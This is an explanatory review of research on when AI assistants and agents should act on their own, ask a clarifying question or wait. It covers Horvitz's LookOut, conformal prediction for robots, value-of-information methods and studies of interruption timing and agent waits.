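Users chose how much LookOut did by itself. In manual mode, it acted only when they clicked its icon, though it could show a red check mark when it would otherwise have stepped in. In the basic automated mode, it opened and filled in Outlook's windows and asked questions through ordinary dialogue boxes. In "social-agent" mode, an animated character asked questions aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away".

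Users could also enter their own utilities, or skip the calculation and set the two thresholds directly, much as Maes and Kozierok's users set their "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds. Under Horvitz's equations, someone who sets a high threshold for acting is in effect giving unwanted actions a low utility, whether or not they have thought about it that way.

When LookOut could not find a specific day and time in a message, it did less on its own. If the message mentioned "next week", for example, it opened the calendar at that week and left the user to choose a time. Even when LookOut guessed wrong, the calendar usually opened near the right date.

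If a user ignored a spoken question, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when p was higher, or when it detected the user saying "hmm". LookOut also held back its offers while people were reading. Horvitz collected timings from several users and found that they wanted more time with longer messages, though this time levelled off for very long ones. He reported no test of whether LookOut saved people time, or whether the full rule worked better than a fixed threshold.

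### The twelve design principles

Horvitz also listed twelve principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation. The table groups them by purpose and gives his numbering in brackets.

| Purpose | Principles |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to help | Automate only where this has real value over doing the job by hand (1). Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals (2). Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties before acting (4). |
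| Choosing when to approach the user | Take the user's attention into account when timing a service (3). Ask about important uncertainties, but count the cost of needless questions (5). |
| Keeping wrong guesses cheap | Let users start and stop the service directly (6). Make poor guesses easy to reject (7). Do less when less certain (8). Let users complete or refine the result (9). |
| Working together over time | Behave courteously (10). Remember recent exchanges, so that users can refer back to them (11). Keep learning from what users do (12). |

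The principles for limiting the harm from wrong guesses raise u(act, no goal). If the manager can dismiss an unwanted appointment with one key, that utility might rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The threshold for acting without asking would then fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Designers can therefore make an assistant more helpful by making its mistakes easier to reject, even if its predictions don't improve.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

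Horvitz's rule needs an accurate p, and language models can be very confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that can tolerate inaccurate probabilities. A robot using KnowNo asks for help whenever more than one action is plausible. The method uses a statistical technique called *conformal prediction* to set how probable an action must be to count as plausible.

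One example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", given when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability.

To set the cut-off, the researchers first run this procedure on about 400 practice scenarios with known right answers. Each scenario's score is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. For a target success rate of 85%, they find the score that about 85% of the practice scenarios fall at or below. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

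If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that option is left and the robot goes ahead. When the model's probabilities are poor, the cut-off is looser, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right action in at least the target share of new scenarios. The person picks the right action whenever the robot offers it, so the robot should complete at least that share of its tasks. For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, so the guarantee covers the entire job.

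This is an average, so it gives no assurance about any particular scenario. It also counts all mistakes equally, whether the robot puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl or heats a metal bowl. A robot could meet an 85% target even if most of its failures were in dangerous scenarios.

The guarantee also requires that new scenarios resemble the practice ones and that the person answers correctly. The text given to the model must describe the objects properly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. In a kitchen experiment, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, above its 85% target, but completed the task in only 76%.

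The guarantee also does not limit the number of questions. When a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, it completed 74% of its tasks, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method that planned equally well asked at 72% of the steps. When the researchers tried GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, it favoured certain letters regardless of the options. The planner still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, up from 67% with the original model.

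*INSIGHT* (2025), which compares conformal prediction with a trained model for predicting when a robot needs help, notes that conformal prediction's guarantee formally holds only when the calibration and test data come from the same distribution. An office assistant could lose its guarantee if the company moved to a new building and everyone started writing about different rooms.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated language models on questions they answered alone, then let them read other agents' answers. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%, though the questions were the same. With the largest single model tested, a system that used these sets to choose between acting and asking for help acted on the wrong answer in 71% of the affected cases.

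*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) gives a partial solution for cases where the mix of situations changes. Its algorithms use a classifier to recognise the kind of situation. The guarantee depends on how well calibrated that classifier is, so designers still need some accurate probabilities.

### Working out what an answer is worth

Unlike conformal prediction, *value of information* methods take into account how much depends on the answer. They come from 1960s decision theory and, like Horvitz's rule, compare utilities. They measure an answer by how much it should improve the decision that follows.

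Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language-model agents. The agent has a belief b, which gives a probability to each thing the user might want. V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under that belief. For a possible question q, the agent considers each answer y that the user might give, updates its belief to b_y, and finds the best action under the new belief. The value of the question is:

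VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum is over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. If no question is worth that burden, the agent acts on its current probability estimates.

The appointment example fits this formula. At p = 0.5, the assistant's best choice without asking is to wait, which is worth 0.65. If the manager tells it what she wants, it will get either 1 or 0.9, for an average of 0.95. Her answer is therefore worth 0.30, which is more than the 0.2 cost of asking. The value of her answer peaks at 0.34, when p is 0.57, so no question was worth asking once she was busy and the cost had risen to 0.4.

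In Dong and colleagues' system, a language model estimates the probabilities, predicts how the user would answer, and revises the probabilities for each predicted answer. Questions must be multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so that there are only a few answers to consider. The researchers tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. The reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times that for correctly guessing an animal, so the agent had reason to ask more questions in the diagnosis task.

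The value-of-information method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. They had an advantage because the researchers tried several settings for each and kept the best, while the value-of-information method needed no tuning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and disease tasks, the method won by 1.36 points when the penalty per question was 0.05, but lost when the penalty was high. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. This suggests that the model overestimated how much it would learn from its questions.

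Some methods instead use *information gain*, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes this approach for agents whose tool calls fail because the user left something out. The two measures can give different results. The inbox assistant might be very unsure why the manager wants to meet a supplier, but if it would book the same hour whatever the reason, her answer has no value for that decision.

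Acting can also provide information, because users correct mistakes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that takes this into account. A language model generates several guesses at what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates how the user would answer a question and, where the user can correct the agent, how they would respond to an action. It asks only if the simulations favor asking over acting.

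The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as those whose answers depend on the year or place. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini where users could not make corrections, two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty gave nearly as many correct answers as REVOIR, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

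In a second test, agents prepared meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Giving ordinary models more time to reason did not make them better at asking. At higher reasoning settings they asked very few questions, and the researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

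REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only with a follow-up. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have so far tested it only with simulated users, and real users may answer less cooperatively.

### Where the calculations go wrong

Probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Suppose the inbox assistant gives an 80% chance that the manager wants an appointment, but she wants one in only 60% of such cases. It creates the appointment, which has an expected utility of 0.64, when asking would have had 0.76. Poor calibration does more harm when the stakes are higher. If a wrong deletion is worth −2 and the assistant gives a 95% chance that the manager wants the entry deleted but is right only 80% of the time, it deletes the entry for an expected utility of 0.4, when asking would have had 0.78.

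Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases. This is worrying because a wrong diagnosis matters far more. The value-of-information method still did well overall, so it can tolerate some error in the probabilities.

The utilities are harder to check. Horvitz supplied default values and let users change them. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification, so a tenth question in a row carried the same penalty as the first. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) suggests estimating how disruptive it would be to interrupt a programmer from signals such as typing pace, idle time, calendar status and recently dismissed suggestions. Researchers have measured some harms of interruption directly, but a system would still have to convert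 lost minutes or irritation into the same units as the value of a finished task.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes Gumbo, an assistant that watches a user's screen and offers suggestions. A language model estimates the probability that a suggestion is useful, its benefit, and the downsides of showing or withholding it, and Gumbo applies Horvitz's rule to these estimates. Too many suggestions still got through, because the rule applies to each one separately, while a user's patience depends on how many have already appeared. The developers added a limit of one suggestion a minute.

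*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' method on customer-service tasks. It did not reduce the burden on simulated users, which was scored at 30.7 out of 100, compared with 29.5 when agents could ask freely. The agents also did slightly worse at the tasks. The original method might have done better, but the result is a reason to test such rules outside the tasks their designers chose.

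Zhang and colleagues calculate how much a user must mind being asked before a limit on questions is worthwhile, rather than assuming a value for the user's attention. They rate the burden of a question at about one unit if it is clear and necessary, and up to three if it is confusing and needless. A limit of three questions per task suits users who would give up more than about two points of task score, out of 100, to avoid one unit of burden. Unlimited questions suit everyone else. Users who know roughly how much they mind being asked can then choose for themselves.

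Some decisions should not depend on utilities. If a forbidden action merely carries a penalty, a large enough expected benefit will outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to a choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, warns against handling authorisation through penalties. A designer can instead remove forbidden actions before comparing the rest. If the manager has told the assistant never to touch room bookings, it would then leave them alone even if it calculated that one was almost certainly a duplicate.

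Horvitz's equations also allow for only two cases, that the user has the goal or does not. But a manager looking at two identical-looking calendar entries might want to delete the first, delete the second, keep both, or check with a colleague. Value-of-information methods can give each possibility a probability, and KnowNo can offer them as separate options.

Both approaches still have trouble with possibilities the model has not listed. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by supplying the possible actions and questions in advance. REVOIR generates its own guesses about what the user wants. If none of them allows for a colleague who booked two rooms, they may all favour deleting the second entry. The calculated value of a question will then be close to zero, and the assistant will delete the booking without asking. KnowNo's option E offers some protection because it covers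 cases where the right action is missing from the list. But the robot will ask only if the model gives that option enough probability to keep it in the set.

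## What an interruption costs and how to time it

Horvitz's rule for choosing between acting, asking and waiting accounts for the effort of answering a question. The worked example put that effort at 0.2, or 0.4 for a busy manager, with no source given for either number. The actual loss from an interruption depends on what the person is doing, how long the interruption lasts, and whether she can find her place again.

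The most serious effect of an interruption can be that people lose their place in a task. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew who were going through their preflight checklist at Detroit when air traffic control called with new taxiing instructions and a warning of possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew dealt with the call but never went back to the checklist. They took off without setting the flaps properly, mistook the resulting trouble for windshear, and crashed.

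### From the alert to the resumed task

Suppose the office manager is checking a long invoice when her inbox assistant wants to ask about the two identical-looking calendar entries. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, set out a timeline that fits this case:

1. A chime alerts her that a question is waiting.
2. She switches from the invoice to the question. The time between the alert and the switch is the *interruption lag*, which she might use to finish adding up a column.
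3. She handles the question. She remembers that a colleague booked two rooms, and tells the assistant to keep both entries.
4. She closes the question and returns to the invoice.
5. She works out where she was and resumes. The time between her return and her first action on the invoice is the *resumption lag*.

A designer who counts only the handling time will underestimate the loss. People are slower just after switching even between very simple tasks, so some resumption lag always remains. The manager may also go back to the wrong line of the invoice, which could do more harm than the delay.

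In earlier research that McFarlane reviews, interruptions improved people's performance in some settings but reduced it when the work was complex. Another study linked interruptions that people could neither predict nor control to stress, which can affect their work afterwards.

Much of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the experimenter chooses the task and knows when it stops and restarts. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) instead studied how people suspend and resume computer tasks in the field. Their tool logged which programs and windows people used and when email and instant-message alerts arrived.

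### Why people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain the resumption lag as a memory problem. They define a *goal* as a mental representation of an intention to act, such as "check the delivery charge on line 14". Earlier computer models of thinking often kept goals in a *stack*, where finishing the newest goal always brought back the one beneath it, intact. Altmann and Trafton argue that people have no such store and forget goals the same way they forget anything else.

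In their model, each goal has a level of *activation*, and the most active goal directs what the person does. Activation depends partly on how often and how recently the person has used the goal:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the time in seconds since they formed it. While the person concentrates on the goal, n rises by about ten a second, by Altmann and Trafton's estimate. Once the person turns to something else, n stops rising while T continues to grow, so the goal fades.

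Suppose the manager concentrates on line 14 for one second before a 30-second phone call, which gives her goal an n of 10. By the end of the call, T is 31 and the goal's activation is ln(10 / √31), or 0.59. Six seconds before the call ends, the caller asks her to send a form, and she thinks about that for one second too. At the end of the call, this second goal has an activation of ln(10 / √6), or 1.41, so she will probably think of the form before line 14.

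If she had concentrated on line 14 for two seconds before picking up the phone, its activation would be 1.26, much closer to the newer goal's. Activation also fluctuates at random, so with a gap that small the older goal would sometimes be the more active one. But she shouldn't do this for every goal, because one that is very active now will get in the way later, when she has finished with it and needs to think about something else.

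The other source of activation is *cues*. Seeing something she associates with a goal makes the goal more active, and Altmann and Trafton think a suspended goal needs this help to become more active than newer ones. A cue works only if she noticed it with the goal in mind before she turned away. A pencil mark beside line 14 will help if she made it before the call. A highlight that the software adds during the call isn't associated with the goal, although it could still show her where to look.

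A moment to prepare should therefore help, because during the interruption lag a person can strengthen her memory of the goal and connect it to something that will still be on the screen when she returns.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a pile of disks between pegs and often have to put one move aside until they have made others. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people during a related puzzle, the Tower of London. People took longer to recover their goal when they had suspended it for longer, as the model predicts. They also took longer after a more complex interruption. Hodgetts and Jones concluded that limits on mental processing may matter as much as the passage of time, so a brief question that needs hard thought could still be disruptive. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, built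 on the theory to model how people remember things they intend to do later.

### Whether a warning helps

Trafton and colleagues tested whether preparing for an interruption helps people, using 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory. The participants planned tank missions on a computer, allocating fuel and ammunition. Ten times in each 20-minute session, the computer interrupted them for about 30 seconds with a different task, classifying objects on a simulated radar screen. Nine people had no warning. For the other eight, a pair of eyes flashed on the screen eight seconds before each interruption, and the software froze the keyboard and mouse so that they could think but not work.

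The participants thought aloud, which let the researchers count how often they prepared. Those who got a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, while those who got none prepared for 3.1, though nobody had told either group to prepare. Most often they set a goal for later, such as reducing a tank's load of ammunition, and otherwise they repeated facts about the current state of the work. In 79% of cases they referred to something visible on the screen, which fits the idea that people look for cues.

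In the first session, people with a warning resumed about four seconds faster, but the warning added an eight-second pause, so it took more time than it saved. By the second session there was no reliable difference, because people without a warning had learned to resume more quickly. Trafton and colleagues think one or two seconds of warning would be enough, but they did not test a shorter warning. With so few participants, they could also have missed a small benefit in the later sessions.

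The software in this experiment made it harder for people to find their place than most programs do. After each interruption, it moved the mouse pointer to a corner and deactivated every window to keep participants from using them as bookmarks. A designer can instead leave the pointer and windows as they were. Weng, Huber and colleagues (2017) note in *Interruptions, visual cues, and the microstructure of interaction* that visual cues relating to an interrupted task can help people recover. An assistant that puts its question in a side panel, with the invoice still in view, keeps such cues available without making anyone wait.

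### Four ways to deliver an interruption

McFarlane compares four methods of deciding when an interruption reaches a person. For the inbox assistant, they would work as follows:

- With *immediate* delivery, the question covers the invoice as soon as the assistant has it, and the manager must answer before she can continue.
- With *negotiated* delivery, the assistant signals that it has a question, and she decides when to open it, or whether to open it at all.
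- With *mediated* delivery, another program receives the question and chooses when to pass it on, for example when she seems less busy.
- With *scheduled* delivery, the assistant saves its questions for fixed times, such as once an hour.

McFarlane tested the methods on 36 volunteers, most of them recruited from an engineering school. Their main task was a video game in which diplomats jumped from an overrun embassy and the player moved stretcher-bearers to catch them. Each diplomat had to bounce at three places to reach safety, and 59 jumped in each four-and-a-half-minute trial. The interrupting task was to match coloured shapes, by colour or by shape, 80 times per trial. Each matching problem hid the game, which kept running.

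In the immediate version, each problem appeared right away. In the negotiated version, a blank problem flashed for 0.15 seconds, and the player pressed a key to open or hide the waiting problems. The mediated version generally held problems back until few diplomats were in the air. The scheduled version switched to the matching task every 25 seconds. The table shows which methods did best and worst. McFarlane found no significant difference between methods listed together.

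| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Few key presses per diplomat saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
| Promptness in dealing with problems | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Few problems left undone | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Few wrong matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Speed once a problem was on screen | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |

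For example, one participant in two trials with 118 diplomats saved 80 without interruptions, 65 with negotiated delivery, 46 with immediate or mediated delivery, and 39 with scheduled delivery.

With negotiated delivery, people chose their own moment and did better at the game, but they kept problems waiting longer and left more of them undone. Immediate delivery made people respond promptly, but they made more mistakes in both tasks. McFarlane recommends negotiated delivery unless small differences in promptness are critical. Under that rule, the inbox assistant would use a quiet signal for most questions, but would phone if eight visitors were already standing in reception without a room.

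Altmann and Trafton suggest that control over timing helps because people can fit the two tasks together. McFarlane saw that this control helped some of his participants more than others. Some seemed to keep track of the game in their heads, so they could place the stretcher-bearers for the next catch, solve one problem, and return in time. Others ignored the problems while the game was busy, then solved the whole queue and returned with no idea what they had missed.

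Seventeen of the 36 participants liked negotiated delivery best, but each of the other methods was the favourite of at least five people. People also tended to play best with the method they preferred. McFarlane had asked them beforehand to rate how well they handled interruptions, but these ratings did not predict their results. For an office program, letting people try several methods would therefore be a better way to find out which suits them than asking them to describe themselves during installation.

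McFarlane warns against generalising too far from one laboratory task. His game could not pause, so every second away from it hurt the player's performance. A manager who leaves an invoice for a minute loses only her time and her place, so the game may exaggerate how much she would gain by choosing when to deal with an interruption. An assistant's questions are also often related to the work in hand, whereas the two tasks in the experiment were unrelated.

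### Waiting for a natural break

Bailey and Konstan (2006) reasoned that the gap between two tasks should be a good time to interrupt, because people free up mental resources when they finish one task and commit them again when they start the next. Their experiment compared interruptions between tasks with interruptions during them. Participants worked on main tasks that included adding, counting and reading, and were interrupted to read news headlines or think about stock-market decisions.

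In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey looked more closely at moments within a task. They modeled how people divide a task into steps and used the models to predict when mental load would be high or low. Interruptions at different moments had different effects on people's emotional state and on what the researchers call positive social attribution, which is roughly how considerate the interruption seemed. Timing can therefore change how people feel about an assistant, even when its questions are the same.

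Most work has many possible breaks of different sizes. A manager working through a pile of invoices reaches a small break after each line, a larger one after each invoice, and the largest when she finishes the pile. Powers studied coarse and fine boundaries of this kind in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (2019). A system that waits for the largest break will disturb her least but may delay its question for hours.

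An assistant can decide how long to hold a message by comparing the work saved with the harm done by the delay. Suppose that interrupting the manager in the middle of an invoice would lose her six minutes of work, and interrupting her at the end would lose her one. Holding the message until then saves five minutes. If each minute of delay does as much harm as losing 0.1 minutes of work, the assistant can wait up to 50 minutes for the break. If a customer is on the line and each minute of delay is as bad as losing five minutes of work, it should wait no more than one minute. In practice, an assistant would have to estimate these numbers and the time until the next break. A maximum waiting time would limit the harm if it guessed wrong.

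A lack of notifications can also disrupt people if they keep checking for messages that have not arrived. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, recorded people's software use for two weeks to study how email alerts, or the lack of them, affected their efforts to keep up with new mail. A manager may stop checking if she knows that her assistant saves everything for eleven o'clock, but she may keep opening the inbox if she knows only that it is holding some questions back.

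Some apparent breaks in a task come slightly too early for an interruption. Altmann and Trafton discuss *postcompletion errors*, such as taking cash from a machine and leaving the card behind. The main goal helps people remember the remaining steps, but only until they achieve it. If the assistant asks its question just after the manager has paid the invoice, she may forget to file the receipt. It is better to ask after the last small step, although software cannot always identify that step.

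### Estimating how busy someone is

Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, conclude from earlier research that delaying an interruption until a better moment can reduce its effects on people's speed, errors and mood. To do this automatically, a system has to estimate the person's *interruptibility*, meaning how much an interruption would disturb them at that moment.

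McFarlane's mediated condition is a simple example. The software counted the diplomats on screen and delivered a matching problem immediately if there were none or one. With two, it waited until more than two problems were in the queue. With three, it waited for more than four problems, and with four or more diplomats, for more than six. The rule took account of the player's workload but also limited the backlog, so a busy spell could not delay the problems forever.

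This mediator had nearly perfect information about the game, yet players saved no more diplomats than with immediate delivery. This may be because they had no warning and had to finish the whole queue before returning to the game. Players also found these interruptions harder to predict than negotiated or scheduled ones. A good estimate of workload may not be enough if the person cannot tell when the next interruption will come.

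Office software has much less evidence to work with. It can record typing, mouse movements, open windows and calendar entries, and it may have a microphone or camera, but none of these measures thought directly. A manager who hasn't touched her keyboard for two minutes may be working out a difficult total, talking to a colleague, or making tea. If the software guesses wrong, it may interrupt her at a bad moment or hold a message for no reason. The mediator also needs supervision, since she will sometimes want to know what it is holding and why.

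An assistant can avoid part of the problem by combining methods. It could use its estimate only to choose when to show a small signal, and let her choose when to open the question. If the estimate were wrong, she would be distracted only for the moment it takes to glance at the signal. But if the signals came too often, she might stop noticing them.

### When an assistant should join a conversation

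In a group chat, an assistant has to fit in with several people at once. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PITCH, a benchmark that tests the timing of a message separately from its quality. For the benchmark, 89 people held typed conversations in groups of two to four about research or about planning a trip or event. They then read the transcript and wrote factual messages that would have helped, such as an explanation of a term or the price of a hotel. Each person marked the best place for a message and the earliest and latest acceptable places, or said that it should not appear at all.

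The result was 384 messages from 35 conversations, with 1,091 judgments about their timing. People agreed on a single best place for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one place that everyone in the group would accept. This shared window was typically about three turns long, so an assistant would often have some choice, but not much, about where to place a message.

Wang and colleagues gave the messages to 15 AI models, some at more than one reasoning setting, and asked them where in the conversation each should go. When the models saw the whole conversation, they chose a place that someone in the group considered ideal 57.8% of the time. When they saw one turn at a time and had to decide immediately, the figure fell to 19.0%. In that case, 46.4% of their placements were too early for everyone in the group, and only 1.0% were too late for everyone. Showing the models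 the next five turns raised their accuracy only to 22.4%.

The task is hard for people too. Outsiders who read the conversations turn by turn found an ideal place 23.7% of the time and were too early 39.7% of the time. The best of 28 model configurations found an ideal place 32.8% of the time, although the top score among that many is likely to be partly luck. The average result therefore does not show that every model times its messages worse than a person would.

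The models' written reasoning helps to explain why they spoke too soon. In 92.8% of the cases where they justified speaking, the only reason given was that the message was relevant to the current turn. The reasoning mentioned waiting for a better moment in 0.14% of those cases. A hotel price is relevant as soon as someone mentions the trip, but the group may still be arguing about which city to visit. To time the message well, a model would have to compare the value of sending it now with the likely value of sending it later.

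PITCH is a weak test of whether a model stays silent when it should, because the participants wrote the messages to be useful and found a place for them in 96% of their judgments. They also judged the timing after the conversation had ended. Because the transcripts are fixed, PITCH can't measure how an early message would change what people said next in a live chat.

A negotiated design might work better than trying to predict the perfect turn for an interruption. The assistant could show a small sign that it had found hotel prices, and anyone in the group could open them when the conversation reached accommodation. PITCH does not test this design, and the sign would still be one more thing for the group to notice.

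### Waiting while an agent works

AI agents also break up people's work by making them wait. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *micro-wait* for a wait of up to a few minutes while an agent works on a request. Such a wait is too long to spend watching the screen and too short for much other work. Its length is also hard to predict. One of the 12 daily users the researchers interviewed said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

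Ten of the 12 people often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running commentary hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they had intended.

Leaving during a micro-wait differs from an ordinary interruption. In the timeline of an ordinary interruption by Trafton and colleagues, the person puts down one task, does another, and then goes back to the first. During a micro-wait, the person has to keep track of the agent while doing something else, because it may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. The work may also have moved on when she returns. The cues she noticed before leaving may be gone, and even if she remembers where she left off, she won't know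 from that what the agent has done since.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat that sits next to the agent's chat and can read what the agent is doing. It lists decisions the agent made without instructions and suggests ideas to explore. The user can discuss these with Sidecar and prepare the next request, but nothing reaches the main agent until she sends it.

The researchers tested Sidecar with 16 employees of a large technology company, who made short videos or simple web applications with and without it. The typical wait was a little over a minute either way. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it. They also said that their attention felt less divided and that they made more progress when they had Sidecar.

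Sidecar gives people something to do in the tab where the researchers measured their presence, so the design almost guarantees part of this effect. Time in the tab is also an imperfect measure of useful work, since two people used another tab to think of a restaurant name or a logo for their video. Participants reported a higher mental workload with Sidecar. They liked having to think about the problem, but spent effort working out how some suggestions related to the main task, particularly those that looked several steps ahead.

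The people interviewed did not want more pop-ups. An early version of Sidecar displayed cards only during waits and removed them if the user ignored them, but they appeared suddenly and drew too much attention. The researchers replaced the cards with a permanent panel in which only the text changes, and the software offers nothing new while the user is typing to the agent. This is close to McFarlane's negotiated method, because the information is available and the user decides when to read it.

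Pu and colleagues also tried to have a language model predict how long each wait would last. The predictions were not accurate enough and tended to overestimate the wait, so Sidecar adds suggestions gradually as the wait continues. Its users still don't know whether they have time to leave. For jobs that reliably take a long time, such as compiling a research report, some products tell people to do something else and notify them when the work is ready.

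## When an agent on a long task should ask

When an agent should ask a question depends on its work as well as on what the person is doing. Suppose the office manager asks her inbox assistant to arrange review meetings with 20 suppliers, but forgets to say whether they will meet in person or by video. If the assistant asks before it sends the first invitation, her answer will apply to all 20. If it asks after sending 15, her answer will help with only the last five, unless the assistant also corrects the earlier invitations, which would leave 15 suppliers with two conflicting ones.

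### How an answer loses value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, put an upper limit on what an answer is worth at each point in a task:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VoI(0) is the value of having the missing fact at the start, and VoI(t) is its value at time t. C(t) is the agent's *commitment*, the share of its actions that already depend on the missing fact. Suppose that knowing the type of meeting at the start would save the manager an hour of corrections. After five invitations, C is 0.25 and her answer can save her at most 45 minutes. After 15, it can save her at most 15 minutes. The saving may be smaller because fitting new information into half-finished work takes effort.

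The formula assumes that the agent cannot undo what it has done. If the 15 invitations are still unsent drafts, the assistant can rewrite them in seconds, and a late answer may be worth more than the formula allows. Gulati and colleagues also define C awkwardly, as a share of the actions taken so far, which would make it 100% after a single invitation. The limit makes more sense if C is a share of the whole task, as in this example.

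They use the formula mainly to predict how quickly different kinds of information lose their value:

- The *goal* is what the agent should produce, such as a spreadsheet.
- An *input* is something the agent needs to find, such as the right file.
- A *constraint* is a rule for the work, such as a price limit.
- *Context* is background knowledge, such as who belongs to "the team".

If an agent guesses its goal or context wrongly, the mistake affects almost every later step. A missing input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by searching on its own.

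### Supplying the missing fact at different times

To test these predictions, Gulati and colleagues gave agents 84 tasks with missing information. The tasks came from a larger collection that Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created in *LHAW* by removing facts from complete instructions. Some used software tools and took 6 to 20 actions (the MCP-Atlas benchmark). Others were office jobs in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany) or repairs to real program code (SWE-Bench Pro).

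In over 6,000 runs, the agents received full instructions, incomplete instructions, or incomplete instructions followed by the missing fact. The fact arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model usually needed with full instructions. It was sent as an ordinary message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measured how much an answer helped separately from whether an agent could tell that it needed one.

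The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three tries succeeded. A case is one model working on one task.

| Missing fact | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
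| Context | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Context | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The clearest result is for MCP-Atlas tasks whose instructions left out the goal. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as those with full instructions, but learning it at 70% no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the models assumed JSON. When they learned the intended format at 10%, they used it from the start. When they learned it at 50%, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90%, all three had already finished the job in the wrong format.

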